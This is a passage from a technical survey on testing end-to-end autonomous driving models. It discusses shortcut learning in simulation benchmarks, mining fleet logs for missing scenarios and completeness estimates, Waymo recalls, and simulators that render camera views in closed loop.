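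All these comparisons have to allow for chance. Bulat and colleagues ran one variant five times with the same traffic seed, a number that is supposed to make the simulation repeatable. The runs produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. They matched exactly until a collision, after which CARLA's physics engine diverged. A single pair of runs that end differently is therefore poor evidence that the changed object mattered. A fall from 100 to zero over several routes and seeds is stronger evidence.

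The driving score can also mislead, because it rewards progress. At the blocked gap widths between parked cars, SimLingo pushed through and averaged 52.2, while the agents that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

### Changing only the images

The cleanest tests of the hypothesis change only the camera images and keep the road, traffic and physics the same. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used image-generating networks to redraw a simulator's camera images while the car drove, turning the scene into, for example, a desert, a forest or a dust storm. An automatic check discarded images in which the shape of the road had changed.

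They tested four small lane-keeping models this way and found 600 failures, in which the car left its lane or hit something. That was about 20 times as many as they found with the simulator's built-in weather and lighting. A list of road curvature, lane width and speed would not distinguish the failed runs from the successful ones.

Poor image quality explains part of this number. Of the 600 failures, 411 came from the redrawing method whose images human viewers rated the least realistic of the three. The other two methods still produced 189, and 69 of the 600 occurred in "sunny", "summer" and "afternoon" scenes, which were close to the training data. Baresi and colleagues also tried the approach on InterFuser, a larger model that drives through CARLA's cities with cameras and lidar. In ten scenarios with the original images, it had no collisions or red-light violations. With redrawn images,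 it ran 25 red lights and hit vehicles three times, although the redrawing was designed to leave traffic lights and vehicles unchanged.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a small end-to-end steering model in a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre city street. A computer in the car added effects such as rain, glare or blur to the live camera images before the model received them. Real rain would also have reduced the road's grip, which stayed the same here. Some effects that had barely changed the model's output on recorded images made the real car leave its lane or collide, while others that looked serious on recordings had little visible effect on how the car drove. A steering error of a few degrees in one frame changes what the camera shows in the next, and a fixed recording can't reproduce that.

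Some models are more sensitive to appearance than others. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, compared vision-language-action models, which adapt a network pre-trained on images and text so that it outputs a driving path. They gave the models the same 12,146 recorded moments with clear and degraded images and scored each four-second plan out of 100. At half brightness, one model's average fell from 89.5 to 80.4, while another's fell only from 90.9 to 90.4. Adding snow to the images reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models. A tester who compares two models in clear weather may therefore pick the one that does worse in snow, even when every vehicle is in the same place.

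### What speaks for the parameters

Physical parameters can still be useful for testing learned models. TFv6's corridor curves show a sharp change within a few centimetres of gap width, and even SimLingo, which never stops, passes wide gaps cleanly and hits the cars at narrow ones. A model can use the width of a gap and also respond to what stands beside it. Physical parameters predict outcomes less well in some scenarios. When TFv6 had to turn left across oncoming traffic, it collided at long gaps as well as short ones, and its boundary could lie anywhere between 1.5 and 6.6 seconds.

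Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, found that three vision-language-action models respond to the relevant part of the image. Obscuring the road user that mattered changed the planned path, but applying the same degradation at a matched position elsewhere did not. Models that depended mainly on general image quality would have changed their plans in both cases.

The categories that people use for scenarios also predict difficulty to some extent. In *Fail2Drive*, the four strongest models lost 54% of their combined score on average when they had to do something new, such as wait at a blocked road. They lost 34% when they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and only 7% when they had to brake for an unfamiliar animal or sign. When the new objects were irrelevant, such as a crowd standing on the pavement, most models lost very little.

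But human expectations can also be badly wrong. *LaWanle* (2026) tested leading end-to-end models in simulations of real streets, on ordinary turns that a learner driver can manage. The models completed 36% of the turns on average, and the best completed 68%. At-fault collisions with other vehicles made up only about a tenth of the failures. Tests based on a catalogue organised around other road users, like the one from PEGASUS, would therefore focus on the wrong problems.

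Ling and colleagues compare human descriptions with a model's internal features more indirectly. SimLingo can write a short description of the scene before it plans a path, which helps on some routes and harms on others, and they tried to predict when it would help. A complexity score based on weather, traffic density and the number of events on the route gave a success rate of 71%, about the same as the best result from switching the descriptions on at random. A small network using SimLingo's internal features reached 76%, but a version trained on a different driving model reached only 72%. The human description apparently doesn't capture what makes a scene difficult for SimLingo in this respect, which also appears to differ between models.

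People devised all the new tests and wrote each one down as a scenario, including a blocked road, a missing cone and an ordinary car that ignores the right of way. *Fail2Drive* can therefore be read as finding gaps in CARLA's catalogue that new scenarios would fill. Adding scenarios works for the gaps that researchers have found, but it is less convincing as a general answer because the relevant details came to light only after experiments on particular models. Adding every candidate detail is also impractical. If engineers add the 14 objects of the identity ladder and ten kinds of lighting to a grid of 10,000 parameter combinations, it grows to 1.4 million.

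Rule-based systems can also fail in scenarios they weren't designed for. The extended PDM-Lite achieved a near-perfect result, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it specifically to handle the new scenarios, so its score proves only that the routes are solvable. When Bulat and colleagues used PDM-Lite on scenarios that nobody had prepared it for, it hit a vending machine at the edge of its lane in all 36 runs. It also doesn't register the street barriers, so they didn't test it on that family of scenarios.

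The most serious limitation of this evidence is that it comes from relatively small models trained on simulated driving with only a few kinds of obstacle. TransFuser++, HiP-AD and SimLingo have roughly tens to hundreds of millions of trainable weights. Commercial systems are far larger and learn from a much greater variety of real roads. A model that has passed thousands of different construction sites should be less likely to rely too heavily on cones. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute PlanT 2.0's shortcuts mainly to its data, and they restrict their claims for *Fail2Drive* to simulation.

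More varied data probably removes many shortcuts, but mostly the ones it covers. Fu and colleagues trained a model on blurred and dimmed images as well as clear ones. Its average loss under those two conditions fell from 2.2 points to 0.4. It also handled motion blur, a similar condition, better than before, but hardly improved on image noise or heavy compression. Pre-training on large collections of images and text does not guarantee robustness either. SimLingo was pre-trained this way and had the largest relative fall of any camera-based model in *Fail2Drive*.

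The hypothesis is therefore false in general for the research models, and how badly it fails depends on the model and the scenario. This evidence includes no comparable paired tests of a commercial system, so the size of the effect in commercial systems is unknown. A developer could measure it by rerunning part of the catalogue with the listed parameters fixed and the objects, surroundings and light varied. If the results barely change, one run can reasonably represent others of its type. Most scenario-based claims about risk depend on this being true.

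### When the test scenarios were also the lessons

Shortcuts are hardest to detect when a model is tested on the same scenarios it was trained on. A model that has learned to change lanes whenever it sees cones passes every test in which the cones are in their usual place. Gerstenecker and colleagues criticise CARLA's established benchmarks for testing models on new routes but reusing the scenario types and objects from training, so a good score may reflect memorisation.

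An experiment with PlanT 2.0 suggests how large the effect may be. The model scored 28.6 out of 100 on CARLA's official validation routes when its training data included other drives in the same simulated town, and 13.4 when Gerstenecker and colleagues trained it without that town. Memory of the town is one possible reason for the difference, but the second model also learned from less varied data. Nearly 40% of the original training data came from the town, and the researchers replaced it by repeating the remaining data.

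Public catalogues encourage this overlap, even when nobody intends to cheat. Regulators have good reasons to publish their tests, since manufacturers need to know what they must achieve and outsiders need to understand what a pass means. But a developer who knows that the test includes a cut-in from the left at 15 metres can generate thousands of similar cut-ins and add them to the training data. This is ordinary good practice, and it makes the model better at that kind of cut-in. But as with software that developers fix until it passes its tests, a pass is then weak evidence about other situations.

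Suppose a vehicle meets 100 equally common types of difficult situation and fails in 10% of each. A public catalogue contains 24 of these types, so testing on them gives the correct overall failure rate, 10%. The developer then trains the model on those 24 types until it fails in only 0.1% of each, while its failure rate on the other 76 stays at 10%. The failure rate in the tests has fallen a hundredfold, but the overall rate has fallen by only about a quarter, to 7.6%. If the training also helps with the unpublished types, the overall improvement is larger, but tests from the catalogue can't show by how much.

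To try to prevent this, *Fail2Drive* prohibits developers from using its routes, scenario definitions or new objects for training or fine-tuning. The rule covers models, but developers can also improve the other software in a driving system. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed a layer of driving skills and coordination rules around several existing end-to-end models. Coding agents revised this layer after analysing records of test drives, first on two versions of a benchmark called Bench2Drive and then on *Fail2Drive*. The weights of the driving models never changed, but the complete system had been revised using *Fail2Drive*'s scenarios seven months after they were published. Any later score on those scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar ones.

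Huang and colleagues dealt with this by testing on *Fail2Drive* before using it to make any revisions, and by keeping another set of 36 routes, Longest6, out of the revisions entirely. With the added layer, one model's success rate on the first version of Bench2Drive rose from 75% to 93%. On the reserved routes, its driving score rose from 25 to 52 out of 100. The improvement carried over to the reserved routes, but the system still earned only about half the possible score there, despite nearly solving the benchmark it was developed on.

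## Can fleet logs reveal scenarios that the catalogue lacks?

People thought up the new scenarios in *Fail2Drive*, so the benchmark contains only what occurred to them. A company with thousands of cars on the road can also search its recordings, or logs, for situations that nobody thought of, such as sheets of ice sliding off trucks. Engineers also search logs for more examples of a type they already know, such as cut-ins in heavy rain. ISO 21448 likewise has one clause for known unsafe scenarios and another for exploring unknown ones, according to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023).

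Engineers call searching logs "scenario mining", and most published methods for it find more examples of known types.

### Searching for something that already has a name

The oldest approach applies rules to tracked objects. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan dataset of recorded driving, sets out the procedure:

1. Software goes through all the recordings once and computes simple facts about each moment, such as a vehicle's speed or whether it is in two lanes at once.
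2. Engineers combine several of these facts into a database query. A cut-in, for example, might be a vehicle that is briefly in two lanes and ends up just ahead of the ego vehicle.
3. Software adds the ten seconds before and after each match.
4. People check 100 matches for each type, and refine or drop any query that returns too many false ones.

This gave nuPlan 73 scenario types with reliable labels. The project gave lower priority to finding matches that the queries missed, which is reasonable when the aim is to grade a planner. The HighD test in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* produced over 200,000 scenarios, all of the ten types that the researchers chose beforehand.

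In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) replaced hand-written queries with ordinary sentences. They compiled 10,000 descriptions, such as a vehicle turning left across the ego vehicle's path in the rain, for 1,000 short recordings from Argoverse 2. In their best method, a language model receives a description and a list of simple functions, such as "turning" or "changing lanes", and writes a small program that combines these functions. The program picks out the matching road users from the tracked objects.

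The score, out of 100, measures whether a method found the right road users, followed them correctly and got the times right. The program-writing method scored 50.1 with tracks computed from the sensor data and 64.8 with the dataset's reference tracks, so better perception would close less than a third of the gap to 100. Matching pictures of each object to the description scored 17.2, less than returning every object of the right class (19.2). The winner of a public contest in 2025 scored 53.4.

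*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 38.5 in the 2026 contest. The simple baselines it started from scored 22.1 at most, so the two years' scores aren't comparable, and the lower top score doesn't show that the methods got worse. Programs in *RefAV* failed on descriptions that involved weather or lighting because no function existed for them. AutoMine lets programs query a vision-language model about the weather, the road surface or attached cargo. Together with more robust motion functions, this produced the largest single gain, from 24.0 to 31.5.

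AutoMine was also the best entry at identifying which moments contain a match. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of matching moments found and the share of other moments rejected, was 77.2%. As with criticality filters, most of the moments flagged for a rare scenario would be false matches. If both shares were 77% and one moment in 10,000 matched, AutoMine would flag about 3,000 moments wrongly for each one it flagged correctly.

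Text search makes it much easier to look for odd combinations, but somebody still has to think of what to search for. Davidson and colleagues also watched every video in the validation and test sets, because their functions couldn't express many of the interesting interactions. A person watching a video can notice something that has no name yet. Those sets contain 300 clips, or about 75 minutes of driving, but nobody could watch all the video from a fleet that drives millions of miles a week.

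### Letting software propose the types

Clustering groups traffic episodes without a predefined list of scenario categories. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied it to three-second episodes from the HighD dataset, describing each by the positions and speeds of one vehicle and up to eight neighbours. Their network compresses an episode into 64 numbers, replaces these with the nearest of a fixed number of patterns, and reconstructs all the vehicles' movements from that pattern alone. Training adjusts the patterns to improve the reconstructions, and each pattern then represents one type of traffic.

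The resulting types may be ones that no engineer would have listed. But engineers set the maximum number of types, and the network assigns every new episode to one of them, however badly it fits. The reconstruction error, a rough measure of fit, was about eleven times as large on episodes held back from training as on the training episodes, although both sets came from HighD. The patterns evidently described new traffic much less well. The network also received only positions and speeds, so it couldn't have distinguished a truck shedding ice from any other truck.

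Novelty detection looks for recordings that fit a learned model poorly. One version trains a network to compress and reconstruct ordinary recordings, and flags whatever the network reconstructs badly. Other versions convert each scene into features and flag scenes that lie far from every known cluster, or measure how far events departed from what the system under test predicted. These methods can find a scenario type that nobody has named, but an unusual scene is often harmless. A lorry with strange paintwork may be further from the training data than a child about to run into the road. People therefore have to review the flagged recordings and recognise why a scene matters.

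Both approaches require that the recording was kept. A fleet's sensors produce terabytes of data, so software in the car often uses triggers to select which seconds to save. One common trigger is a takeover by the driver. It is useful because a driver may take over for any reason, including one that the catalogue lacks, but it depends on the driver noticing the problem, and a robotaxi has no driver. Another trigger, hard braking, captures surprises that the car reacted to, but may save nothing when the car fails to react to a danger.

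A third trigger uses a model that runs in the background. It plans a path from the car's sensor data but does not control the car. The car saves the recording when this path differs sharply from the one it takes. Comparison with a human driver can expose mistakes that two versions of the same model would share.

### How much is still unseen?

One testing expert told Song and colleagues that their company continuously adds scenarios from road data to its collection. A team that works this way needs to estimate how many scenario types it hasn't found yet. The simplest aid is a saturation curve, which plots the number of distinct types found against the number of events recorded. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. A flat curve is encouraging, but rare types may still be missing, because a type that occurs once in ten million kilometres hardly affects the slope.

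Some measures of completeness cover only the types already in the catalogue. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) estimate how well a set of recordings captures the range of each known activity, such as braking, but leave the question of missing scenario classes to later work.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, address that question with the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many cards a collector must buy to complete a set. Their method works like this:

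1. Sort the recorded events into types and calculate each type's share.
2. Add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability, say one in 10,000, and scale the other shares down to make room.
3. Simulate drawing events at random until every type has turned up, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the simulations. A team that has recorded more events than this without meeting a new type can conclude, at 95% confidence, that no missing type is as common as the imaginary one.

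The simulation usually needed about 3,000 events for an imaginary type with a probability of one in 1,000, and 300,000 or slightly more for one in 100,000. These numbers again follow the rule of three, by which finding one rare type with 95% confidence takes about 3/p draws. They differ from the rule only when some known types are also very rare. In one of the four example distributions, the number for a one-in-1,000 type rose to 46,000 because the simulation also had to draw known types with probabilities as low as one in 10,000. A team that only wants to know about undiscovered types doesn't need to include those known types in the calculation.

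Roßberg and colleagues ran the same calculation on their clusters, with an imaginary type of one in 1,000:

| Types in the catalogue | Events needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

They conclude that this contradicts Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of types made no difference. The disagreement looks smaller than that, because finer clustering leaves some types with very few episodes, and the simulation has to run until those appear, as in the earlier example. When the imaginary type is as rare as one in 100,000, all three catalogues need about 300,000 events. But the number of types still matters in practice, since Roßberg and colleagues had about 14,000 episodes, which is more than enough with 64 types and less than half of what they need with 128. They had also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane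 were about equally common, so the shares don't reflect real motorway traffic.

The Good-Turing estimate doesn't require an imaginary type. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes, according to *STADS* (2018), which uses it to estimate how likely the next test of a program is to reveal a new kind of behaviour. *NOVA* (2026) gives the formula:

Chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ events recorded

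This works because, if one event is removed from the log at random, its type will be missing from the rest only if that type occurred once. The share of events whose type occurred only once therefore shows how often one more event would have been new.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 events, and 20 of them belong to types seen only once. Then about 20 ÷ 100,000, or 0.02%, of future events will be of new types. If the cars record one event every ten kilometres, that is one event of a new type per 50,000 kilometres. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would initially record about 130 such events a week.

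The estimate is uncertain, since a count of 20 could easily have been 15 or 25. The general guarantees are weaker, as *NOVA* puts the error on the order of 1/√N. For 100,000 events, that is about 0.3 percentage points, or sixteen times the estimate. The formula also assumes that all events are independent draws from the same traffic. Hauer and colleagues make the same assumption, and warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios found in the mountains.

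The way engineers define types matters even more. Suppose the 20 single events are a falling ladder, a falling mattress and 18 other kinds of lost cargo. Merging them into "object falls from vehicle" creates one type with 20 examples and drops the estimate to zero, while treating every event as unique raises it to 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the idea to deployed machine-learning systems, treats defining these types as a key step. It also extends the estimate to types that the system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably.

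For an end-to-end model, each group should ideally contain scenes that the model treats alike. Engineers could cluster the model's internal features and count the clusters that appear only once in the logs. But retraining changes those features, so engineers would have to repeat the count for each version, and SCOUT's blind-spot problem would remain.

The estimate also does not measure severity. The 0.02% might consist entirely of strange but harmless trailers. Even an estimate of zero would not rule out the falling sheet of ice from the earlier example, which occurs once per ten million kilometres and alone exceeded the permitted crash rate. A log of 100,000 events, at one event every ten kilometres, covers only a million kilometres, so it would probably not contain one.

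### Grouping failures instead of traffic

An end-to-end model's failures may not follow traffic types at all, so some researchers collect the failures first and sort those. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, describe how companies do this by hand. Product managers receive failures from the road and ask a data team to record and label similar scenes, which often takes weeks and thousands of dollars per scenario. CorrectAD automates the process:

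1. Software runs an end-to-end model on recordings and keeps the scenes in which its planned path leads to a collision.
2. Experts describe the causes of a sample of failures. A language model reduces the descriptions to keywords, and a clustering algorithm groups them into categories.
3. For each failure, a vision-language model examines the video with the driving model's detections, forecasts and plan drawn on top. It chooses a category and describes what went wrong.
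4. The system writes a request for training data, finds existing scenes with similar descriptions and generates new video from their layouts.
5. The driving model trains on the old and new data, and the cycle starts again.

This corrected 62.5% of the failures on the public nuScenes dataset and 49.8% on a harder in-house one, and collision rates fell by 39% and 27% respectively. On nuScenes, the average collision rate fell from 0.31% to 0.19% for UniAD, but only from 0.22% to 0.20% for a second model, VAD.

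Starting from failures is a better way to find missing scenarios, because low sun can become a category even if the catalogue has no entry for light. But people and a vision-language model still name the causes. If a driving model failed because of an odd combination of shadow and road texture, the system might record a plausible but wrong explanation. The system also records a failure only when the planned path hits something, so a path into an empty closed lane would count as a success.

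Crash reports are another source of failures. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) point out that standard test templates may vary two cars' speeds and ignore context such as roadworks. They started with 2,295 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles from NHTSA's records and removed those with redacted descriptions, leaving 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both parties were going straight or turning, because their simulator could reproduce those easily. Of these, 91% happened at intersections.

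The researchers sorted the crashes into 20 clusters and used language models to produce one simulated scenario for each. The models rewrote the crash description, chose speeds and distances, and adjusted them to bring the vehicles closer together. The scenarios revealed failures, but the driver under test was a simple rule-based policy, so the results don't show how an end-to-end model would perform.

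The filtering also makes missing scenario types harder to find. It removed nine tenths of the crashes, including those with unusual movements such as reversing. When the simulator can't reproduce a crash, the rewriting step substitutes a plausible alternative, so a truck that sheds ice might become an ordinary truck that brakes.

### A towed pickup and a closed freeway

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. ABC15 reported that a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup's front end partly in the adjacent turn lane. The collisions led to Waymo's first recall in February 2024, which affected about 444 vehicles, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck*.

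Waymo's catalogue is private, but the published ones include vehicles that intrude from the next lane. Their usual parameters could describe the pickup's distance and speed, but not the detail that mattered, which was that it faced one way and travelled the other. In a statement that Autonomous Vehicle International reprinted, Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which led the car to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. This suggests that the system had a distinct prediction function, as a modular stack does, but end-to-end models can also produce forecasts, so it doesn't prove that the system was modular.

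The incident also shows that events in a log can be dependent. One badly towed pickup caused two collisions, so the type would appear twice and be excluded from a Good-Turing count of types seen once.

By June 2026, Waymo cars had entered closed freeway construction zones in more than a dozen incidents, and the company paused its freeway service and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update, Miller (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. The cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and new recalls followed, one of them again over closed freeway lanes, as Chen (2026) describes in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

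Engineers could already describe roadworks, which belong to the third layer of the PEGASUS scene description. But the PEGASUS scenario types require a challenger and the main ISO 34502 combinations require another vehicle, while a closed lane can be empty. Waymo knew about this type of scenario by June at the latest, yet it needed another recall five months later. Adding the type to the catalogue evidently didn't guarantee that the repair and its tests would cover the variants the cars later met. Waymo described the closed-lane problem by what the cars did and did not name a faulty function, so the case provides little evidence about the system's architecture.

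California's regulator also complained that a Waymo car had tried to pass a highway patrol car performing a traffic break, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. In a traffic break, police deliberately hold back the vehicles behind them. A search based on movements would classify this as a case of slow vehicles ahead, where overtaking is often the right response.

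The table sets the search methods against the two recalls. The entries follow from how each method works rather than from tests.

| Method | Pickup towed backwards | Closed freeway lane |
|---|---|---|
| Rules over tracked objects | Needs a rule comparing heading with direction of travel | Needs cones and signs among the tracked objects |
| Text search | Needs someone to think of the description | Needs someone to think of the description |
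| Clustering by position and speed | Looks like one vehicle closely following another | Looks like driving on an empty road |
| Hard-braking trigger | May save the recording only at the impact | Saves nothing if the car drives on |
| Comparison with a human driver | Works if the person gives the pickup more room | Works if the person obeys the signs |

### What never reaches the log

Comparison with a human driver performs best in the table, but it only works if a person has driven past the same hazard in a car that was recording. Years of driving on city streets won't give a fleet any recordings of closed freeway lanes. Recordings of human drivers also omit risks that come from automation, such as a sudden stop for a shadow.

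Recording triggers also bias the log. If a car saves only hard braking and takeovers, a Good-Turing estimate from its log applies to the next saved event rather than the next event on the road. Engineers can reduce this bias by also saving a small random sample of ordinary driving, although that sample will contain few rare events.

A log's size also affects whether it contains rare scenarios. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would have a 95% chance of meeting the falling sheet of ice within five weeks, if it drove where trucks carry ice. Argoverse 2's 1,000 recordings add up to about four hours. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is small by industry standards, but companies keep most of their larger logs private. Even among the crash reports that Parashar and Fan collected, about one in six (384) had redacted descriptions.

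Outside researchers therefore have little material for studying which scenarios are missing, and they have published little on this question for end-to-end systems. Practitioners at a car company gave the completeness of testing for such systems one of the two highest ratings among 12 open questions. Song and colleagues searched the literature for an answer and found 159 papers, only one of which was relevant.

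## Can a simulator show an end-to-end model what it would see on the road?

When engineers find a scenario in a fleet's logs that is missing from their tests, such as a sheet of ice sliding off a truck, they can test a modular planner on it with a made-up object list. An end-to-end model needs camera images of the ice, the truck and the road, and each new image has to reflect what the model has just done. If the model steers left, everything in view must shift right.

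An open-loop test, which uses recorded video, can't show a model what it would see as a result of its own driving, because the recording doesn't change with the model's plans. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the limits of such tests with the end-to-end model UniAD, which was retrained on artificial emergencies. In an open-loop test on new emergencies, retraining cut the error in the model's planned path three seconds ahead from 16.8 metres to 2.0. But in a closed-loop test, where the images changed with the model's own driving, its collision rate only fell from 66.7% to 65.2%.

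### Three ways to produce the images

A game engine, such as the one in the CARLA simulator, draws each frame from 3D models of roads, buildings and vehicles. Engineers control every object and can put the camera anywhere, but the images look artificial. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a vehicle detector on CARLA images. It scored 0.632 on CARLA images and 0.129 on real images from the nuScenes dataset. A detector trained on real images scored 0.591 on the same dataset. They attribute most of the drop to differences in the sensor data, such as image processing and compression, and note that detectors also do worse when moved from one real car to another with different sensors.

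Reconstruction builds a scene from a recorded drive. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that learns the colour and density of every point in that scene from the recorded images. To draw a new view, software follows a ray from each pixel into the scene and adds up the network's outputs along it. Gaussian splatting is faster. It stores the scene as many soft, coloured blobs and projects them onto the image. Theocharous and colleagues rendered a scenario with splatting in about 35 seconds, compared with about 90 for a NeRF-based renderer. Both methods can store each vehicle separately, so engineers can delete a car or send it along a new path.

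The simulated street looks real because it is rendered from real images, but only from viewpoints near the original camera positions. If the ego vehicle swerves two metres to the left, the renderer may have to show a side of a parked van that the cameras never filmed, which can leave holes in the image or misshapen vehicles. Moving another car causes the same problem, since a car filmed only from behind may have to be shown from the front. Theocharous and colleagues chose cars that had been filmed from suitable angles and repaired the images with a second network, but still discarded 71 of 259 scenarios. The limited range of viewpoints is a problem for safety tests because an emergency manoeuvre takes the vehicle off its recorded path.

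A generative world model is a network that predicts the next frames of a video. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. At each step it receives a text description of the weather and light, its memory of earlier frames, and a sketch of the scene from the ego vehicle's new position, with lanes as lines and vehicles as boxes. It can produce a snowstorm or a car with a mattress on its roof, even if nobody recorded one on that street.

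But the network fills in whatever the inputs don't specify. A box gives a car's position and size, for example, and the network generates details such as its paint and brake lights. An end-to-end model may respond to those details, and the tester has only loose control over them. The images can also lag behind the driving. The four-camera version of OmniDreams generates 16 frames at a time, or about half a second at the 30 frames per second of its training video, and a new steering command can affect only the next batch. During one batch, a car closing at 40 km/h covers nearly six metres.

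Developers already use world models in this way. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), a test begins with recorded driving from before the critical event, so that the driving model has time to perceive and respond. The world model then generates what follows. The system also supports training, and internal road testers have reported better driving as a result, though only qualitatively.

A simulator can produce realistic images and still have unrealistic physics. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that CARLA doesn't simulate potholes or brick roads, which have a large effect on real driving.

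### Crash tests from recorded streets

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) used a NeRF to build crash tests modelled on those of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. They took 14 recorded street scenes, removed the moving traffic and put back one vehicle on a collision course. This vehicle stood in the ego vehicle's lane, approached head-on or crossed from the side. If the ego vehicle did not react, the two would collide after about four seconds. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes.

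A run without a collision scored 5. After a collision, the score was 4 × (1 − impact speed ÷ impact speed without any reaction), with a minimum of zero. Halving the impact speed therefore earned 2 points.

The researchers tested UniAD and VAD, two camera-based end-to-end models, with and without a correction step that moves the planned path away from places where the model predicts other objects will be. UniAD normally includes this step and VAD doesn't. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that keeps the car at its current speed unless UniAD's detections show an object less than two seconds ahead, in which case the car brakes.

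| System | Collisions, stationary vehicle | Collisions, head-on | Collisions, side | Collisions, average | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% | 0.73 |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 1.84 |
| VAD without correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% | 0.66 |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 2.75 |
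| Simple braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% | 2.65 |

In the first column, UniAD's uncorrected plan hit the stationary vehicle nine times as often as a crude rule that used UniAD's own detections, so the model had usually detected the obstacle and still planned a path into it. Seyam and colleagues later found the same pattern in newer models.

Those newer models crash less, but published collision rates differ between papers. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) reports a collision rate of 59.4% for a model that builds on a language model. Seyam and colleagues measured 28.0% for SparseDrive, and 12.2% after retraining it on emergencies generated to challenge it. Theocharous and colleagues measured 52.7% for the original SparseDrive and 28.2% after their own retraining.

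Much of the disagreement about the original model comes from the runs with stationary vehicles. Theocharous and colleagues report collisions in 56.3% of these runs. Seyam and colleagues report an average score of 4.935 out of 5, which implies collisions in at most 6.5%, since every collision lowers a run's score by at least one point. The cause is unclear, but a difference in how the two teams processed the model's output might explain the gap, given how much the correction step changed UniAD's results. A NeuroNCAP figure therefore means little without the exact configuration used to produce it.

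NeuroNCAP also omits rain and pedestrians, whose changing body shapes the renderer can't handle. It has no traffic behind the ego vehicle, so braking hard is nearly always safe. When Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on scripted emergencies with full braking as the right answer, its collision rate fell from 37.5% to 33.1%. With a calculated escape route as the right answer, the rate fell only slightly further, to 30.8%. On a real road, a car that brakes fully for every threat could cause rear-end crashes, which NeuroNCAP would never show.

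### Fifteen rebuilt intersections

DriveE2E tests models in ordinary traffic instead of emergencies. Yu and colleagues selected 800 clips from 100 hours of video recorded by roadside cameras above 15 intersections in Beijing, and rebuilt the intersections in CARLA. The model under test takes the place of one recorded vehicle and has to complete its route without a collision or traffic violation.

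The high cameras are useful because a car's own cameras miss road users hidden behind others. When the researchers deleted the road users that the ego vehicle's cameras hadn't seen, three of four models had higher driving scores, with VAD's rising from 62.3 to 65.9. A scenario rebuilt from one car's recording may therefore be slightly too easy.

The table shows the share of clips that four models completed successfully.

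| Behaviour | UniAD | VAD | MomAD | TCP (path version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing with other vehicles | 40.6% | 38.9% | 19.4% | 25.0% |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 46.4% | 32.4% | 23.5% | 28.6% |
| U-turn | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Yellow light | 53.3% | 23.5% | 47.1% | 40.0% |
| Going straight | 39.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 21.2% |
| Left turn | 65.2% | 46.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| Right turn | 52.4% | 41.7% | 20.8% | 14.3% |
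| Stopping at a red light | 100% | 22.7% | 18.2% | 88.9% |
| All | 47.0% | 35.0% | 29.6% | 25.5% |

VAD and MomAD did worse at red lights than with pedestrians and cyclists, although Yu and colleagues regard stopping at a red light as easier than dealing with other road users. The results for UniAD and TCP fit that ranking. A tester who skipped red lights because they seemed easy would have missed one of the main weaknesses of VAD and MomAD. Individual figures are rough because the evaluation used about 200 clips in all. The U-turn rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests about five U-turn clips. The researchers also trained UniAD and VAD only briefly on the new scenes.

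Other vehicles in DriveE2E replay their recorded movements and don't react to the ego vehicle. In one failure, VAD pulled away too slowly and the car behind ran into it. A real driver would probably have braked, so the collision may be an artifact of the test. Replay is still common in newer closed-loop tests. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driving software openpilot, reports results from the simulator AlpaSim in which all other road users are replayed.

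### The same street in simulation and reality

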